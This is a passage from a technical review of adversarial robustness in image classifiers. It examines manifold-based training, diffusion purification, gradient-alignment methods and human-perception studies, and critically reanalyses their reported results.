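A method from May 2026 takes another approach, keeping the pixel attack but discouraging it from leaving the manifold. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, designed it for datasets in which some classes have very few images. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features a network computes just before its final layer. Each class has a small generator $G_y$ that produces feature vectors from random codes, and the training attack solves

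$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda \min_z \|\phi(x+\delta) - G_y(z)\|_2^2.$$

The second term penalises perturbations that move the features away from those of the correct class. Separately, the method spreads the final layer's weight vectors evenly so that common classes don't crowd out rare ones.

Xian and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on datasets whose largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The method's accuracy under attack was 55.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.6% for the best competing method, and 26.4% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 22.8%. On CIFAR-100, they also tested the method's two parts separately.

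| Training on unbalanced CIFAR-100 | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With the manifold term | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With evenly spread weights | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The manifold term alone added 1.7 points overall and the even spread alone added 2.7, but the full method added 8.7. Clean accuracy rose by 6.2 points with the full method but by less than half a point with either part alone. Either the two parts strongly reinforce each other, or the full method differs from the partial versions in some other way.

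The generators also probably don't represent manifolds. Their training objective, as printed, pairs random codes with random images of the class, so a generator minimizes it by returning the class's average feature vector, whatever the code. The penalty would then only keep features close to that average, which might help rare classes but has little to do with the shape of a manifold.

Xian and colleagues also state a theorem that training on their objective controls the loss under any attack within the pixel budget, up to an error that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. But a larger $\lambda$ makes the training attack weaker, and a real attacker can ignore the penalty. A network trained on examples that stay on the manifold can fail against such an attacker, as Lin and colleagues' latent-trained network did, with 0.25% accuracy under PGD. Xian and colleagues tested their method only against pixel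 attacks, so their results don't show whether it helps against attacks along the manifold.

### Robust accuracy and the human ceiling

Pixel attacks can also change an image's true class, even within the usual perturbation limits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a large Wide-ResNet on 500 million mostly synthetic CIFAR-10 images. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% against AutoAttack at 8/255, the latter a record at the time.

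They then showed the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced an image that clearly looked like the wrong class. Others no longer showed any clear object.

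To estimate a human ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label every image the network got right. They combined this with people's average score on the remaining images to get 90.46%. Their scaling laws, which predict robustness from model size and the amount and quality of training data, also level off near 90%. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

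The attack probably doesn't account for all of the missing 10%. People labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions, so roughly a third of their errors would have occurred anyway, since these tiny photographs are sometimes hard to recognise. The ceiling also depends on the network, because the attack was designed to fool that network and not people. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team, but there is little doubt that label-changing attacks exist at 8/255.

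The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that a ten-step training attack changed into something between a horse and a dog. Such an image is still labeled "horse" in adversarial training, so stronger training attacks may increasingly teach the network to ignore real differences between classes.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L network for ImageNet with 62.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255 and 79.7% accuracy on clean images. The 62.3% comes from a sample of 1,000 images, and the network was among the 24 highest-ranked on RobustBench in February 2025. Newer networks may well have passed both this figure and the 2024 record for CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets for the two datasets differ by a factor of two, so the two percentages aren't directly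 comparable, and neither measures resistance to attacks along the manifold.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Attacks on adversarially trained networks can reliably change people's judgements when the budgets are larger. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs by attacking ResNet-50 networks. They showed each altered photograph to people for a fifth of a second, then had them choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

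At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, perturbations generated using a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 stopped people from reporting the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same length generated using an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, didn't work. The effect was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

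A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between natural ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. It corresponds to a typical change of about 20 of the 255 steps in every pixel value. But it is about five times the greatest length that the 4/255 benchmark allows, so this experiment doesn't show that people misread most images in standard tests.

The result strengthens the concern that some of Kim, Seo and Jeon's altered images lay close to the manifold because they had become examples of another class. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 changed pixel values even more, typically by about 28 steps.

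Training with a larger budget didn't always strengthen the effect on people. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 disrupted people's judgements more efficiently than those from networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10. This resembles the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found in the similarity between gradients and diffusion scores. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as to disrupt a separately trained network of the same kind, so the match between people and robust networks was only partial.

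*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies the opposite case, images that look different but produce much the same response in a network. People recognised the images made for an adversarially trained network better than those made for an ordinary one. Adversarially trained networks therefore seem to share more of people's insensitivity to irrelevant changes, as well as some of their sensitivity to relevant ones.

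### Natural-looking images that robust networks misread

People and robust networks can share sensitivities and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by searching the latent space of BigGAN for images that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks labeled differently. One network might label an image "lion" and the other "race car". Ten people then chose between the two networks' labels for each of 1,008 images.

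In this design, people decide what each image shows, a check that the latent attacks on CIFAR-10 lacked. The participants largely agreed with one another. The majority choice of the others predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time on the images designed to test that network.

The scores are near chance partly because of the test's design. The two networks always disagreed and people had only two options, so exactly one network matched each answer and the average had to be 50%. One network could still have done clearly better than the others, but none did. Another 17 robust networks that were not used to create the images give a better estimate of the gap between networks and people. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

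The generator received a mixture of both class labels, so many of these images probably lie near a boundary between classes, where some errors are excusable. But the agreement among people suggests that most of the images weren't ambiguous. Adversarially trained networks therefore make real errors on images from a generator's manifold, although a search for disagreements can't show how common such errors are in ordinary photographs.

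## Whether closeness to the manifold makes a model robust

If closeness to the manifold makes a classifier robust, increasing closeness should increase robustness. Researchers have tried this by moving altered images back toward the manifold before classifying them, and by training classifiers to have gradients that point along it. Both approaches help, but stronger attacks have erased much of the reported benefit, and the remaining benefit doesn't simply increase with closeness.

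### Purifying images before classification

Several defences leave the classifier unchanged and put a purifier in front of it, which replaces each input with a more natural image. MagNet (2017) uses autoencoders trained on clean images. Defense-GAN (2018) searches for the latent code whose generated image is nearest to the input. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, raises an image's probability one pixel value at a time. Since adversarial perturbations for ordinary classifiers point almost entirely off the manifold, accurately projecting the input onto the manifold should remove most of them.

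These defences did well against attacks on the classifier alone, but much worse once attackers accounted for the purifier. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations, and PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with the classifier. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* that Defense-GAN relies partly on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attacker without making the classifier more robust.

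DiffPure (2022) uses a diffusion model as the purifier. It adds random noise to the image, then runs the model's denoising steps. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object.

The noise also makes DiffPure hard to evaluate. An attacker computes gradients for one random draw of the noise, but the defence purifies the image with another. Attackers usually deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how estimates of DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 fell as the attacks improved, and add their own.

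| Evaluation of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiffPure's original evaluation, AutoAttack with estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over noise draws | 46.84% |
| A separate re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| Same noise in attack and test, another group's estimate | 16.8% |
| Same noise in attack and test, Liu and Wei's estimate | 23.7% |

The last two estimates assume that the attacker knows the noise in advance. A real attacker should do less well if the defence draws fresh noise every time, though existing attacks already reduce accuracy to about 46%. The fixed-noise estimates are still better evidence about the manifold, because they exclude the protection that comes from the attacker not knowing the noise.

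That protection is large. When Liu and Wei made attacks for one draw of the noise and tested them on another, accuracy was still 77.4%. The perturbations for the two draws had an average correlation of 0.08, and averaging gradients over many draws raised the correlation with the best attack to only 0.17.

Liu and Wei explain this by picturing all perturbations of a given length as a sphere around the image, on which the successful ones form a cap around the best adversarial direction. To test the idea on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier, they gradually turned random perturbations toward the adversarial direction. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly, as expected at the edge of a cap. New noise in the purifier moves the cap, so an attack aimed at its old position usually misses. This kind of protection doesn't require the purified image to be closer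 to the manifold.

### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei found that a purifier moves attacked images further from the original photographs rather than restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and the largest change to any pixel value grew from 8 to about 81 steps out of 255. The distance also grew on ImageNet, when the perturbation was random, and when the denoising steps involved no randomness.

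However, these distances are measured to the original image, not to the manifold. A purifier could replace a cat's fur with slightly different but equally natural fur, and the result would be on the manifold but some distance from the original. Liu and Wei's FID measurements are consistent with this, since purification made the attacked images, as a set, more like clean ones. But when they compared purifiers and noise levels, a lower FID didn't consistently go with higher robust accuracy. A distance measured image by image might still predict robustness better than FID does.

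Moving images toward an estimated manifold can also remove useful information. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) compared DiffPure with a purifier trained to reproduce the clean image from its attacked version. Their image-quality scores on ImageNet correspond to typical changes of about 14 steps per pixel value for DiffPure and 5 for the other purifier. They argue that diffusion models pull unfamiliar images, such as photographs with shifted colours, toward the training data, even though the classifier could have handled them unchanged. They designed their attacks without taking the purifier into account, so their results are better evidence about lost detail than about robustness.

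### How purification compresses perturbations

What did predict robustness was how much a purifier shrinks the differences between nearby inputs. For a purifier $f$ with its noise held fixed, Liu and Wei define the compression rate of a perturbation $\delta$ as

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

and average it over small random perturbations. A rate of 0.25 means that the perturbation is a quarter as long after purification. The centre of the compressed region is the purified version of the clean image, $f(x)$, which may be far from $x$ itself. This is how purification can move images away from the originals and still protect them.

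If a purifier shrinks every perturbation to a quarter of its length, an attacker needs a perturbation four times as long to fool the classifier behind it. Liu and Wei therefore measured the longest perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each purified image, and used the purifier's compression rate to predict the robust accuracy of the whole system.

| Purifier, 100 steps | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under fixed-noise PGD |
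|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added, then random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Denoising without randomness | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good, though somewhat high for two of the purifiers. This is understandable, because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can search for the ones that shrink least. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 150 produced the same relationship. For example, with added noise followed by random denoising, the compression rate fell from 0.552 to 0.201, and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

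The manifold still has a role in this explanation. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, each small step of size $h$ along the score multiplies a perturbation in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $h = 0.001$, a hundred steps leave about 90% of a perturbation in a direction with variance 1, but less than 0.01% of a perturbation in a direction with variance 0.01, so the purifier removes off-manifold differences and keeps most on-manifold ones.

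A perfect projection onto a flat $k$-dimensional manifold would have a compression rate of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for random perturbations. The rate of 0.231 corresponds to 164 dimensions, more than most estimates for CIFAR-10. A projection onto 26 dimensions would have a rate of 0.09 and should protect the classifier much better, at least until attackers switched to on-manifold changes. Adversarially trained models also remain vulnerable to these changes.

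Purification therefore supports a limited causal claim, that removing off-manifold differences between inputs makes a classifier more robust. Moving inputs close to natural images isn't enough, because two almost identical inputs could end at different natural images with different labels. The benefit is also modest so far. The best fixed-noise result in these experiments was 43.0%, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% without a purifier.

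### Removing low-variance features from the training data

Another approach is to try to change the decision boundary rather than the input. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because their gradients "leak" out of the manifold's tangent space. They use the top principal components of the training images as the manifold and measure the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies within them. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the top 300 components contain 97% of the images' variance but only 5.6% of the gradient's squared length. By this measure, the gradient is less aligned with the manifold than a random direction, which would have 9.8%.

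Their remedy alters only the training images:

1. Project each image onto the top 300 or 800 principal components, which removes the low-variance features.
2. Add random noise along the next ten components, ten times as strong as the natural variation there.
3. Train the network as usual, and test it on unaltered images.

The noise is unrelated to the labels, so a network that relies on those ten directions will make errors. Li and colleagues expected this to turn the boundary until it was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They measured robustness as the average length of the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

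| Training of the Wide-ResNet | Clean accuracy | Squared gradient in top 300 components | Average shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Top 800 components | 90.3% | 0.253 | 0.193 |
| Top 800 components and noise | 89.5% | 0.512 | 0.251 |
| Top 300 components | 86.3% | 0.667 | 0.308 |
| Top 300 components and noise | 80.9% | 0.843 | 0.320 |
| TRADES | 80.6% | 0.446 | 0.725 |

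The preprocessing nearly tripled the size of the perturbation needed, and the gradient's alignment rose with it. Most of the gain came from the projection. With 300 components, adding the noise lengthened the perturbation by only 4% and lowered accuracy by five points.

TRADES, a form of adversarial training, is the important exception. Its network was more than twice as robust as the best preprocessed one, although its gradient was less aligned with the manifold. A simple model helps to separate the two effects. If the boundary is flat and the manifold is too, then

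$$\text{shortest perturbation} = \text{on-manifold share} \times \text{distance to the boundary along the manifold}.$$

The on-manifold share is the square root of the fraction in the table. It is 2.8 times as large for TRADES as for ordinary training, but the shortest perturbation is 6.4 times as long. By this rough estimate, adversarial training also more than doubled the distance to the boundary along the manifold. The preprocessing with noise made the share 3.9 times as large but shortened the distance along the manifold by about a quarter. Turning the gradient toward the manifold can therefore explain part, but probably not all, of the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

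Li and colleagues also compared eight ImageNet networks. The on-manifold share, calculated from the top 400 components, predicted the average shortest perturbation with an $R^2$ of 0.94, slightly better than the 0.90 from the size of the gradient. But the average shortest perturbation was far longer for two adversarially trained networks than for most of the others, which makes a high $R^2$ easy to get. The $R^2$ also fell to 0.32 when the share was calculated from 6,351 components.

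The preprocessing looked weaker under longer attacks. Li and colleagues combined it with another loss function and tested the networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.9% with 10 steps to 29.2% with 50, while a standard adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. The large drop suggests that the 10-step attack missed errors, and an attack better than 50-step PGD might find more. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack.

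### Training gradients to lie along the manifold

The most direct intervention is to reward gradients that point along a known manifold. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, built such a manifold by projecting MNIST digits onto 28 principal components. They trained small networks on the projected digits with the added penalty

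$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}{\|P\,\nabla_x L\|_2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the manifold. The ratio is 1 when the gradient lies entirely within it and grows as the gradient turns away.

The penalty made the gradients slightly more aligned than those of an adversarially trained network. It also improved robustness to the one-step fast gradient sign method. But the gain against PGD was too small for Geyer and colleagues to call the networks robust, and adversarial training did much better. They conclude that robustness implies aligned gradients, but that a network with aligned gradients can still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

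They suggest that a linear description of the manifold is enough to stop a linear attack but not a nonlinear one. But the manifold in this experiment is linear, so a better description wouldn't help. PGD more likely succeeds because the penalty applies only at the training images. After its first step, PGD reaches points where nothing has constrained the gradient. The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, which equates alignment with insensitivity to off-manifold noise, covers only very small random steps, so this failure doesn't contradict it.

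Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have readable gradients instead. Let $g$ be the gradient of the correct class's score and $I$ a target picture. Their loss is

$$L - \lambda_d \cos(g, I) + \lambda_m \|g\|_2,$$

so it rewards a gradient that is short and resembles the target. Most of the targets came from an adversarially trained network, and SmoothGrad made them cleaner. For comparison, they also used targets from an ordinary network and targets with randomly shuffled pixels. The table gives results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 40-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD.

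| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the size of all class gradients | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled targets | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Targets from an adversarially trained network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ budget 80/255 | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

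Even meaningless targets raised accuracy at 4/255 by 28 points, probably because the loss also shortened the gradient. Readable targets added another 17 points. The penalty weights were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the gradient's direction matters as well as its length.

It is less clear that readability is what helped. The targets came from a robust network, so they may have carried information about which features are robust. Targets from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, even though SmoothGrad had made some of them recognisable. The evaluation is also fairly weak. Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over three restarts of the attack instead of using the stricter method of counting an image as misclassified if any restart succeeds. They didn't use AutoAttack either.

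Ganz and colleagues avoided relying on a robust network by aligning class gradients with representative images of each class, taken from real photographs or generative models. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) report in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that this improved robustness on small datasets but helped only slightly on Tiny ImageNet.

### Edges and the size of the gradient

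Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a larger experiment on ImageNet and tested it more rigorously, using AutoAttack at 4/255. They calculated the edges in each photograph, where brightness changes sharply. They then trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, so that the gradients of its class scores pointed in the same direction as the edge picture. This method doesn't use adversarial examples, a robust network or an explicit penalty on the gradient's size.

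For comparison, they trained another network with only a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. For small budgets, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training amounts to the same penalty. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each pixel's gradient strength and edge strength, both on a log scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
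|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.56 |

Raising accuracy from zero to 35% under AutoAttack is a large effect, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take it as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But similarity isn't sufficient. In the same table, the edge-trained network had the highest correlation with edges but was 21 points less robust than the adversarially trained one. Aligning other gradients with edges, such as the gradient of the loss, didn't give good results. Training for direction may also have shortened the gradient indirectly, so it would be useful to compare a network whose gradients are equally short but point elsewhere.

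An edge picture may not be tangent to the manifold either, since brightening every edge in a photograph may produce an unnatural halo. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether readable gradients help than of whether on-manifold gradients do.

The size penalty contains no information about edges or the manifold, yet it produced 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and the same correlation with edges. This fits the idea that readable gradients are largely a by-product of making a network less sensitive while still requiring it to fit the labels.

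Earlier studies had found gradient penalties much less effective, probably because of the networks they used. ReLU units make the gradient jump abruptly as the input changes, so it is hard to reduce by training. When trained with a penalty on gradient size, a ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached only 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 30.0% for one with smooth units. With adversarial training, the choice of unit made little difference: accuracy was 31.6% with ReLU units and 32.6% with smooth ones. Training a model's gradients to have a certain property can therefore fail because the training is difficult, even if the property would help.

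### The region a network assigns to a class

Comparisons across finished networks avoid this difficulty, though they can't establish causes as well as interventions can. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They count a network as confident above a probability of 0.9, so its perceptual manifold for class $c$ is the set of inputs

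$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class probability, clip pixel values to the valid range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal components, using the participation ratio

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

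The ratio is $m$ if the samples vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others. For CIFAR-10, where the maximum possible is 3,072, it was about 10 for the natural images of a class, 250 for the most robust networks and 3,060 for a standard network. Across the 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a standard network's class regions fill so much of pixel space that every image is close to all of them.

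The estimate of 3,060 mostly reflects the way they sampled, however. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3072}{1 + 3072/10^6} \approx 3063.$$

A standard network becomes confident after only a small change to the starting image, so the samples are still almost pure noise. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 130,800, consistent with the reported figure of "over 130,000". A test with CLIP also fits this explanation, because a prompt of random letters produced about the same dimension as a description of a bedroom.

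Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold isn't low-dimensional for any of these networks. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if it assigns an image a probability above 0.9, it does the same for all sufficiently similar images. The set therefore extends in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those directions, rather than how many directions the set extends in.

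The fixed threshold also affects the comparison. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore inside a standard network's cat region but outside a robust network's. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on real photographs would make the comparison fairer.

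### Distance to a class region

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each random starting image moved before it entered the class region. The squared distance was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and fell toward zero as dimension rose. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

This distance runs from an image to a network's class region, not to the natural image manifold. It is longer for robust networks, whereas Kim, Seo and Jeon found that adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the natural manifold. Both can be true because a robust network can require a larger change to an image while that change points more along the manifold.

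Being farther from the other classes' regions is also almost the same as being robust. If no image within the budget belongs to another class's region, no attack can make the network confident in a wrong label. The correlation between robust accuracy and this distance is therefore expected, and it provides little evidence about whether natural-looking adversarial examples cause robustness.

To explain why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

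$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each coordinate of a random image differs from that of the centre by an average squared amount of 1/6. The $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute that whole amount, and the second term is the part of the distance within the ellipsoid's own directions that its radius doesn't cover.

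In simulations with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that an 8/255 budget allows. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring the ellipsoid close enough to explain ordinary adversarial examples.

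The formula also gives little reason to think robust networks need class regions with as few dimensions as natural images. With the radii used in the simulations, reducing $d$ from 250 to 10 raises the distance only from 21.7 to 22.6. If such a low dimension matters for robustness, it must be for a reason the ellipsoid model leaves out. The 18 networks also differ in size, training data and method, so training otherwise similar networks to have lower-dimensional regions would test more directly whether lower dimension causes robustness.

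### Natural directions near photographs and far from them

Salvatore and colleagues also compared the principal components that explain 90% of the variance in natural images of a class with the same number of top components from the network's samples. The two sets were no better aligned than chance for standard networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This seems to conflict with the claim that adversarial training turns gradients toward the manifold.

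Standard networks should show alignment no better than chance, because their samples are nearly pure noise and have no meaningful main directions. The result for robust networks is more informative because their samples have moved far from the starting noise. If these networks had learned the overall shape of the natural image manifold, their samples should vary in largely the same directions as photographs do.

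The results can be reconciled by where the gradients were measured. Studies of gradient alignment calculate the gradient at photographs or at generated images very much like them, whereas the samples here start from random noise. Li and colleagues found that 45% of the TRADES network's squared gradient lay within the top 300 principal components of natural images, compared with 9.8% by chance. Their measure, like the one used here, relies on these components, so the choice of measure probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Adversarial training controls a network's behaviour within a small distance of its training images and may leave the gradients much less natural elsewhere.

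Individual samples also suggest that the most robust networks resemble human perception only in some parts of input space. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its participation ratios were lowest, between 80 and 140. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy were unrecognisable. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Tsipras and colleagues, which were about as robust as this second network or trained with smaller budgets, are the kind whose gradients look meaningful at photographs. A network can evidently have readable gradients at photographs and still classify an image resembling static as a frog with high confidence.
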